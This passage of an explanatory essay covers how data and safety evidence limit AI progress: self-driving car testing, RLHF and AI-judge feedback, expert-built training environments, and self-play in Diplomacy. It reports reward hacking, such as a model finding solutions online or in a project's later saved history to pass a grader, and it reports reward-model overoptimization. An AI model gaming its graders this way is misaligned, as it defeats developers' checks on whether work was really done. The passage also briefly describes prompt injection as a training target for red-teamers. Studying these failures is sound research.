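The quickest alternative to counting deaths is to count injuries or minor collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor events happen often enough for the company to track improvement over only 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard. Using such events as evidence about deaths assumes that both fall together, which may not happen if a machine makes rare mistakes that people don't. A low rate of minor collisions would give no warning of a failure like the one Teoh and colleagues mention, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car from the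 company Cruise, and the car then dragged the person and probably caused further injury.

Near misses provide still more data. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise and count the collisions that would have followed. The accuracy of this count depends on whether the simulated pedestrians and drivers react as real ones would.

Simulation also lets engineers test self-driving software on real fatal crashes. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Engineers can run a new version through the same tests within hours. But all of these crashes began with human errors, so they can't include a situation that only a self-driving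 car would create.

A world model like those in robotics, but trained on driving recordings, could generate new situations as well as replay old ones. To estimate a death rate from its simulated crashes, an engineer has to assume that the model produces dangerous events about as often as they happen on real streets and gets their physics right. The recordings contain few such events, so this assumption is least reliable for the crashes that matter most.

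Another option is to release the cars gradually and accumulate the miles while carrying passengers, as Waymo has done. Kalra argues in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* that wider use would help the cars learn faster and become safer sooner. If the cars are already safer than human drivers, waiting also allows crashes that they would have prevented. But releasing them early exposes the public to the risk before some of the safety evidence is available.

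### Two decades or twenty hours

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that AI will spread slowly through work where errors have serious consequences. They compare driving with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. In both cases, a better system produces better data, which improves the system further. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the one before.

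Waymo's growth fits this account. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, doubling about every six months, whereas a chess program can multiply the number of games it has played within an afternoon. But the history doesn't show how much of the two decades was due to the need to show safety. For many of those years the software could not detect and identify its surroundings well enough for the cars to drive at any scale, and better learning methods helped to fix that.

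Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports an opposing view from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who argues that AI could come to learn from far fewer examples, since people already do. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, or 500 miles at 25 miles an hour. The comparison overstates the gap between people and AI, because the teenager already has years of experience of seeing and moving. Still, it is good evidence that a learner doesn't inherently need millions of miles of driving.

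Better sample efficiency helps less with proving that a system is safe than with training it. No teenager has shown by driving that they are unlikely to kill anyone, because the 275 million miles required is more than 300 lifetimes of driving. Examiners can license new drivers after a short test because millions of similar people have driven before them, with known results. A new kind of AI driver has no such record to draw on, however quickly it learned. Better sample efficiency could shorten Narayanan and Kapoor's loop by reducing the driving needed for training, but the simplest test would still require 3/*r* miles.

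Most AI research avoids this problem, because a failed experiment on a computer injures nobody and a few hundred attempts can reveal a useful gain in capability. Alignment research faces it more often, because some of the failures researchers try to rule out are both rare and severe. To be 95% confident that an AI agent destroys a customer's data less than once in ten million tasks, a developer needs about 30 million tasks without an incident. Computers could run those tasks far faster than cars can drive test miles, but the results would apply to real use only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way in both.

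## Human preference data and its partial replacement by AI feedback

No simple program can check whether a reply is tactful or a summary is useful, so developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Each choice takes seconds or minutes, which is short compared with test driving. AI models can also make many of these choices, so preference data has become the most heavily automated of the slow inputs so far.

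### From a choice to a score

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which merely continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Hired labellers first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The resulting model then produced several answers to each new prompt, the labellers ranked them, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a training program adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

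The reward model gives every answer a number, *r*. The gap between two numbers predicts which answer a person will choose:

*P*(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(*r*(a) − *r*(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(a) − *r*(b)))).

Suppose answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% chance that a person prefers a. The training program then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the person chose a and 1.70 if they chose b, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more than an expected one.

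### From 900 comparisons to 1.4 million

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The comparisons took less than an hour. The robot needed far more practice than anyone could watch, so a reward model trained on these comparisons scored the rest. Across the paper's experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. For a typical Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would cost about $36 and computing $25.

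Training InstructGPT took about 40 contract labellers, who wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to some 33,000. The final practice stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. To save time, each labeller ranked four to nine answers at once. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

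A year later, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat model, according to *Llama 2* (2023). If each comparison took two minutes, the work would take about 47,000 hours, or a little over a week for 1,000 people working full time. Two minutes may be too low, because the examples averaged about 800 tokens and the annotators also wrote the prompts. At ten minutes each, 1,000 people would need about six weeks.

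### Why labels go stale

Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because each round of training changes the language model's answers, and a reward model trained only on earlier answers can quickly become less accurate on the new ones. Meta used its latest models to produce the answers for comparison and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Hiring enough people to finish the comparisons in a week would therefore not have given Meta everything it needed.

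When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going endlessly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Because enough human labels would have cost too much, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. Its choices trained smaller reward models, which in turn trained language models. They then tracked the gold score as each language model moved away from its starting point. Their measure of distance, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a model's output probabilities have changed. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows

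*R*(*d*) = *d* × (*α* − *β* ln *d*),

where *α* reflects the gain from training and *β* the growing harm from the reward model's errors. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the gold score is 1.0 at a distance of 1, peaks at about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and falls back to zero at 7.4, where the model is no better than before training. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

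The same thing happened when the language model was left unchanged and the reward model picked the best of *n* answers. The formula in that case is *R*(*d*) = *d* × (*α* − *βd*). Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits those methods.

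For example, if longer answers are usually better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where people would prefer a shorter one. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

More labels delay the decline in gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that more data raised the gold score. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the earlier study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so developers can't use that study's formula to work out how many to buy.

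Fresh labels also help. If a developer splits the same amount of training into *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of *β* × *d* × ln(*k*). Going from four rounds to eight therefore adds only as much as going from two to four, but it requires four more rounds of waiting instead of two. The prediction assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round.

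Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each. The gap between the reward model and the gold standard shrank, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. These experiments also used a model in place of people, so they can't show how far people's labels differ from what they want.

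### Letting a model judge

An AI judge can label new answers as soon as the language model produces them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used one to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles for the judge, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. A second model then learned from the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produced two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The rest was ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model.

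The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, but people still supplied 135,296 about helpfulness. Crowdworkers also tested the new assistant and found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both. Too much training caused the familiar problem of overoptimization, and the assistant became preachy and told many users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

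Written principles also make it faster to change the goal of training. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers picked the more harmless of two answers, which was often the more evasive one. Bai and colleagues think this taught the older assistants to avoid sensitive questions. Correcting this with human labels means writing new instructions and collecting the comparisons again, whereas a company using an AI judge can edit a sentence and rerun the labelling. Outsiders can also learn what the training aims for by reading 16 principles, which nobody could do by reading 100,000 comparisons.

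### Human and AI labels compared

In a 2023 Google study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one set of models on human labels and another on AI labels, then asked people to judge the results. The evaluators preferred summaries from the models trained on AI labels 50% of the time and helpful replies from those models 52% of the time, neither of which differs reliably from an even split. In a third test, they rated 88% of replies harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, against 76% when it was trained on human labels. Combining the two kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

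Lee and colleagues also skipped the separate reward model and had a general-purpose model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. This performed at least as well as using a reward model. It also avoids the problem of a reward model trained only on old answers becoming less accurate as the language model's answers change, though the language model can still learn to exploit the errors of a fixed judge.

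AI labels are also far cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs between one and two cents, including the AI-written conversation. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $1.8 million from people and $14,000 to $28,000 from AI.

In one comparison, researchers spent equal amounts on human and synthetic data to train three small open models. Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. Human data did little at first but kept improving the models' helpfulness, and at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up. Splitting the money between the two sources did not reliably beat spending it all on the better one.

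These results suggest that AI labels are better value for a small project, while a large developer may still gain from human ones. But an AI judge picked the winning models, and it may favour the style of AI-labelled data. The human and synthetic datasets also contained different conversations and answers, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labellers with AI.

Large developers reveal little about how they mix human and AI feedback. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes this lack of transparency but says that most of them still depend heavily on human feedback. AI feedback has spread beyond preference labels to testing models and scoring with rubrics, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

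A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. For a question about a child's fever, it might give two points for asking the child's age, three for listing warning signs and five for avoiding a dangerous drug. An answer that meets only the last two criteria scores 8 out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic checks used for mathematics and code as a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can verify. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which using automatic checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. Not all rubrics come from hired experts; QuRL, a system in the survey, extracts them from web pages.

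### Where AI judges and people disagree

People often disagree, so even a very good judge can't match everyone's choices. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 81% of choices when annotators called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference.

Some recent AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable AI behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time when checking responses for specific violations, and was about as consistent with the raters as they were with each other. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between the AI judge and people, compared with 91.6% between people. The judge fell slightly short on questions of quality.

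AI judges have done worse on expert work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with panels of three experts on 100 pairs of research plans. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the experts' majority choice 50% of the time, and a vote among three AI judges matched it 69%. The AI judges were also stricter than the experts about whether a plan met a criterion, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but high agreement with people on chat or stories is poor evidence of that.

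An agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose two judges each agree with people 75% of the time. One makes random mistakes, which largely cancel out over many thousands of labels. The other always favours longer answers, and a language model trained on its choices learns to write longer answers.

AI judges have consistent biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that they are swayed by the order of the answers and prefer text that they wrote themselves or that is familiar to them. Developers can correct the first bias by asking the judge twice and reversing the order the second time, as Lee and colleagues did. The preference for familiar text is harder to remove, especially when the judge and the model in training are closely related. Repeating the judgement doesn't expose the problem. The same paper describes two small judges whose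 scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to human raters' scores.

### What people still supply

AI feedback has replaced most of the human labour of labelling preferences, but human labels are still needed to measure how far an AI judge's preferences differ from people's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines a judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from people's. About 900 human comparisons are enough to estimate an agreement rate near 70% to within three percentage points. At two minutes each, that is 30 hours of work instead of 47,000, and 30 people could finish it in an hour.

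People also have to decide what the judge should favour. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research and thought that a larger group should rewrite them. Ouyang and colleagues note that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

Developers can't settle whose preferences should count by collecting more labels. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, a reward model can fit their choices exactly by scoring the brief answer 0.41 higher. A language model trained only to maximise that score will give everyone the brief answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts can also reflect real differences in judgement, which a majority vote would discard. A developer could train the model to ask what each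 user wants, or to learn it from earlier conversations, but would still be choosing how the product should behave.

A more capable AI judge might predict most people's preferences from what they have already written. It would have less evidence about new kinds of product, such as a coding agent that works overnight, because few people know how often they want such an agent to stop and ask permission until they have used one. Ratings from live users provide some of that evidence. More human labels may not help with work that people can't assess, which matters especially for alignment research.

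For ordinary chat, human checks need not delay automated research by more than about a day per round, and a developer could skip them in most rounds. Skipping them is riskier for alignment than for capability. Tests often expose faults in a coding model, but a judge that shares the trained model's bias will keep scoring biased answers highly until somebody compares its choices with people's.

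## Expert demonstrations and hand-built training environments

Almost anyone can say which of two chat replies they prefer, but far fewer people can tell whether a company valuation spreadsheet is sound. Developers who want models to do specialist work pay experts to demonstrate it, write marking schemes for it, and build simulated workplaces where a model can practise. A single practice task can take a specialist a week to create, compared with minutes for a preference label. Most of this work serves capability research.

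### From crowd workers to specialists

Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* includes a short history of the trade by Brendan Foody, who runs the data supplier Mercor. From 2020, developers relied on crowds of low-skilled workers to write example answers and choose between model outputs, but around 2024 they began turning to experts.

According to *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), the change came because models had learned the basics but still failed at long jobs, such as managing a large software project. People earning a few dollars an hour for simple labelling couldn't teach them that. The essay argues for full-time specialists because occasional contractors lack the context for a job that lasts months. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil published it for Mechanize, a company that employs such specialists to build training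 environments, so they were also promoting their own product.

Low-paid data work has continued alongside expert work. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) agreed that the big money had moved to experts, but the researcher Milagros Miceli told him the low-paid workforce was growing. Many people who used to label data or remove harmful posts were now checking that AI models worked as planned.

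### Demonstrations, rubrics and environments

A *worked demonstration* shows a model how an expert does a job. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes an OpenAI project, code-named Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers build financial spreadsheets for $150 an hour. Applicants talk to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then take a test on financial statements and another on modelling. Each banker is supposed to submit one spreadsheet and a written prompt a week, and to fix any faults a reviewer finds before the work goes into OpenAI's systems. At that pace, 100 bankers would produce about 5,000 spreadsheets a year. These details come from documents that Bloomberg saw and from one unnamed person. OpenAI said only that it works with a range of experts, whom outside suppliers recruit and pay.

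Specialists also write rubrics for AI judges. A lawyer might write one for contract review, with points for noticing a missing termination clause, and the AI judge can then use it to grade thousands of attempts.

Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, define a reinforcement learning environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A copy of Airbnb's website is one example. Each task in it has a prompt, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a *grader* that scores the result. A copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often contains only one.

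A model can learn from a single good demonstration, but reinforcement learning needs many attempts of varying quality and a grader that can tell which are better. Demonstrations therefore suit work that experts can easily show but a grader can't reliably score.

### Building one task

Mechanize says its engineers design tasks for coding agents by starting from something that current models do badly. In one example, an agent adds a page to a multilingual app but writes the page's text straight into the template instead of using the app's translation system. New engineers tend to underestimate the agents, so Mechanize advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

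The engineer then writes the prompt. To test for this failure, the engineer might ask for a refund page in an online shop without mentioning translation, and see whether the agent notices how the rest of the app works.

The next step is to build the grader. Ordinary software tests can check that the page loads and that a refund goes through. These tests are reliable, but the prompt has to specify everything they check. An AI judge with a rubric can assess whether the code follows the app's conventions, but it may give the same work different scores. Mechanize combines the two methods.

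The engineer also has to find loopholes, because models learn to score well without doing the work, a problem called *reward hacking*. A model might look up the solution online, or search the project's saved history for a later version that already contains the refund page. Training with loopholes in place wastes computing power and can teach the model to cheat, so they are also an alignment concern.

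Graders can also fail good work. In one example from Mechanize, a prompt told a model to send its finished code to the main branch of a project. The model made its own copy of the project and sent the code there. The grader checked only the original and gave the model a zero. To separate such accidents from real failures, the engineer reads many transcripts, revises the grader and runs the agents again. Mechanize's engineers spend more time on these checks than on any other stage, partly because the agent runs in each round take a long time.

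The task must also be hard enough without being impossible. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen whatever the better ones did, so they learn nothing when every attempt gets the same score. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2 or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%, compared with 6% at a 0.1% success rate. If the model never succeeds, another person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

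### What developers pay

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Developers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use. Mechanize estimates that they also spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a bad task can waste more than its purchase price.

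Transformer reports that developers' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They also cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Some of that computing also produces data; Transformer mentions guesses of around 20%, which would add billions of dollars per company to spending on data.

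Most suppliers are private, and their figures come from leaks, estimates or their own statements. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make general-purpose models. Sacra, which researches private companies, has an unconfirmed estimate that Mercor's revenue had reached a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October. Inc. Russia, relaying an unnamed source from TechCrunch, reports annual revenue of more than $1 billion for Handshake, a competitor, and $500 million for Micro1, which also sells video for robots. These gross figures include the money that suppliers pass on to contractors. Innodata, a smaller, publicly traded supplier, reported revenue of $90.1 million in the first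 quarter of 2026, up 54% from a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*.

The size of the workforce is harder to establish. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that Mercor's network has more than five million experts and announces new funding that values the company at $20 billion. In February, Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported more than 30,000 contractors and payments of over $1.5 million a day. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the leaked documents, reports that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. That is roughly $410 million for the first half of the year.

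Divided among five million people, this would be $82 each, so most of the network can't have done much paid work in those months. At an average of $100 an hour, the same money would pay for 4.1 million hours, or about 3,900 people working full time over that period. At $50 an hour, it would pay for about 8,000 people.

### Latency, throughput or scarcity

A Mechanize engineer takes roughly a week to make a task. The company's job advert, *Junior Software Engineer*, offers at least $300,000 a year, or about $6,000 a week. Each task therefore costs at least about $6,000 in salary, well above the usual price of a task, so Mechanize presumably charges more than most suppliers or sells the same task to several developers. At that salary, $1 billion would pay about 3,300 engineers for a year, and they would make around 170,000 tasks.

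This limit is mostly on throughput, since a hundred engineers can make a hundred tasks in the same week. But engineers can look for a new model's failures only once the model exists, and a model learns little more from tasks it has already mastered. Each new version therefore requires another round of task-building, which takes about a week even with many engineers. This delay hardly matters while versions arrive months apart, but it would matter much more if automated researchers could otherwise produce a new version every few days.

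Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes Mechanize's account as evidence that developers improve models one patch at a time. He doubts that automating AI research would quickly make AI good at everything else. (He refers to a week per environment, but Mechanize's figure is for a single task.) His argument depends on how far each lesson carries over to other work. If practice on a refund page also makes a model more careful with unfamiliar code in general, developers need far fewer tasks. Reed has seen no compelling evidence of such broad learning, although he admits he may be misjudging the method.

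Some fields have too few experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Designing these attacks takes skilled red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire," and that going too fast would produce "slop". Companies can hire red-teamers away from each other by paying more, but training new ones takes time.

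One founder told Barber and Denain the opposite, that finding experts isn't very hard but managing them and controlling quality is. Both claims may be right, because there are many more former bankers than people who know how to attack AI agents. Where experts are plentiful, the limit becomes the supply of supervisors, who have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't having a chatbot do the work. McIntyre's example suggests that a shortage of experts may limit safety training more than, say, training in finance.

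### Why code and mathematics need fewer experts

A program can check many answers in mathematics and code, so one hour of expert work supports a lot of practice. A maths problem with a known answer needs no simulated workplace, and software projects often come with tests that AI developers can reuse as graders. Reed adds that code on the web is the work itself, whereas most writing about other jobs only describes them. For example, a model can read every biography of a president without seeing a record of the decisions as they were made.

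Tests still miss much of what makes code good. Reed cites a finding that on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Judging design still requires expert programmers, though tests can handle the rest.

Routine office work falls between code and professional work in how easily it can be graded. A grader can compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees expect rapid growth in tasks of this kind.

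Law, medicine and management are much harder to score. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a simple script can't measure whether a model would make an effective lawyer, which requires building sound arguments, putting information in context and winning in court. The real result of a case, a treatment or a company reorganisation may take months or years to appear, and may have other causes. Experts have to write rubrics that stand in for those results, then check whether high-scoring answers are good. A rubric for a contract dispute may be no use for a criminal trial, so they have to repeat much of this work for each kind of case.

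### Environments built by AI

AI already does much of the work of building training environments. Mechanize's engineers write little code themselves and instead direct agents that write features and tests and analyse other agents' attempts. The company has also begun to automate parts of task creation and quality checking. Another builder, Idler, says in its *Senior Software Engineer* job advert that demand exceeds what it can deliver, and that it wants an engineer to build AI agents for creating its products. The week an engineer spends on each task therefore already includes a lot of help from AI. More help may not shorten that time, because Mechanize expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers.

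Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that AI will take over more of the work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. In mathematics, an AI can write many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. In software, it can ask a model to rebuild an existing program, then compare the copy with the original. Developers can also watch models fail at real AI research inside their own companies, then have other models write demonstrations, tests and rubrics for those failures.

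This is less convincing for work that AI doesn't yet understand. Transformer describes sceptics who see the problem as circular, because models can't simulate messy real-world work until they have learned from data about it. Even websites are hard to simulate. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many builders have AI write a buggy copy of a site, which is useless for training. For example, if a copied shop loses an order whenever the model opens another page, the model may fail even when it makes no mistake. Forethought also expects data quality to become harder to improve beyond the level of the best human experts.

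None of these accounts compares generated environments with human-built ones. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one on AI-generated tasks and the other on expert-built tasks, and then evaluate both on real jobs that neither was trained on.

Mercor's growth shows that developers still want experts, but it doesn't rule out AI replacing them, because developers may buy more tasks as AI makes each one cheaper. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive less than half of its revenue instead of two thirds. Mercor was seeking investment at the time, so it had a reason to forecast optimistically.

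## Diplomacy, shared tasks and persuasion: skills that depend on real people

Negotiating, sharing a task and changing someone's mind all depend on how another person responds. An expert can write a rubric for a contract without meeting the other side, but whether the other side signs it depends on what they want and whom they trust. Developers can train these skills without hiring people by having a model practise with copies of itself (*self-play*) or with a second model that plays the person. Both methods run at software speed, but they can teach habits that fail with real people.

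### Why copies are enough for some games

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a value *v*, and the first player has a strategy *s* that secures at least that much on average against anybody. If *u*(*s*, *y*) is the average result of playing *s* against an opponent who plays *y*, then

*u*(*s*, *y*) ≥ *v* for every *y*.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, without knowing anything about human habits. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that some self-play methods will find such a strategy in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough model.

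Cooperative games have no such guarantee. Suppose two players each go to the station, the café or the park without talking first. Both score 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. Agent A begins training with a slight preference for the station. Its partner is a copy with the same preference, so going to the station scores best, and soon both always go there. Agent B happens to start with a preference for the park and ends up always going there.

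Each agent scores 1 with its own copy. In a town where people always meet at the café, both agents score 0 with every resident. More self-play can't help, because each agent already has a perfect score in training.

Each meeting place is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Only local habit, not the rules of the game, gives players a reason to prefer one of the three. An agent could learn this habit by watching a single meeting. The amount of human data a real task requires depends on how many such habits it involves and whether an agent can learn them while working with someone.

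### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They give orders to their units at the same time, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Two allies who agree on an enemy can still fail because each expected the other to lead the attack.

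Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used self-play and no human games to train an agent called DORA on a version of Diplomacy without messages. On each turn, DORA proposed sets of orders, estimated an equilibrium among them, and learned from the estimated result.

In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it first. It was still some way from the theoretically unbeatable strategy, because a program that the researchers trained only to exploit its weaknesses beat it 90.5% of the time.

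With seven players, the result depended on who the other six were. The researchers put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a strong program that had learned from human games. DORA scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% that equal players would average. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA was therefore good at the game as other DORAs played it. Even a DORA placed among six copies of a DORA from a separate training run scored only between 3% and 8%. By contrast, an agent that started from human games and then improved through a similar kind of self-play scored 36.3% among six SearchBots.

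DORA did not do badly against all of these programs. It scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that Paquette, Lu and colleagues had trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Skill can evidently make up for unfamiliar habits when the opposition is weak enough. But Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that self-play also did poorly in games with several human players, for the same reason that it did among the stronger imitators.

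### CICERO's 12.9 million messages

Self-play has a further problem in the full game, where players negotiate in private messages. Agents that learn to communicate only with each other can succeed at a task while using language that no person understands. CICERO, the program that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built, therefore learned from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages. At 30 seconds a message, writing them would have taken more than 100,000 hours. The researchers didn't have to wait for these messages because players had already written them while playing for their own enjoyment.

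CICERO's language model learned to write messages like the players', and a separate planning program chose the moves. The planner learned through self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. It looked for a strategy *π* that maximised

*U*(*π*) = *u*(*π*) − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*),

where *u* is the expected result, *τ* is a model of what people would do, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance that also appears in research on reward models. The number *λ* sets how much human habit counts. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best choice is to play each move with a probability proportional to its probability under *τ* multiplied by e^(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the value of the move.

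Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth 0.1 more. The planner plays B 11% of the time with *λ* = 1, 23% with *λ* = 0.1, and 94% with *λ* = 0.02. CICERO gave human habit more weight when predicting other players than when choosing its own moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes evidence that a planner with this kind of penalty can predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation does, while playing much better.

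CICERO then played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Some of its messages contradicted its plans. The researchers suspect that players overlooked these mistakes partly because each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes.

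This result shows that human games combined with self-play were enough for strong play, but not how few human games were needed. A current language model has learned English and many habits of negotiation from general text, so it may need far less Diplomacy data than CICERO did. It would still depend on human data, though people produced that data for other reasons.

### Sharing a kitchen with a stranger

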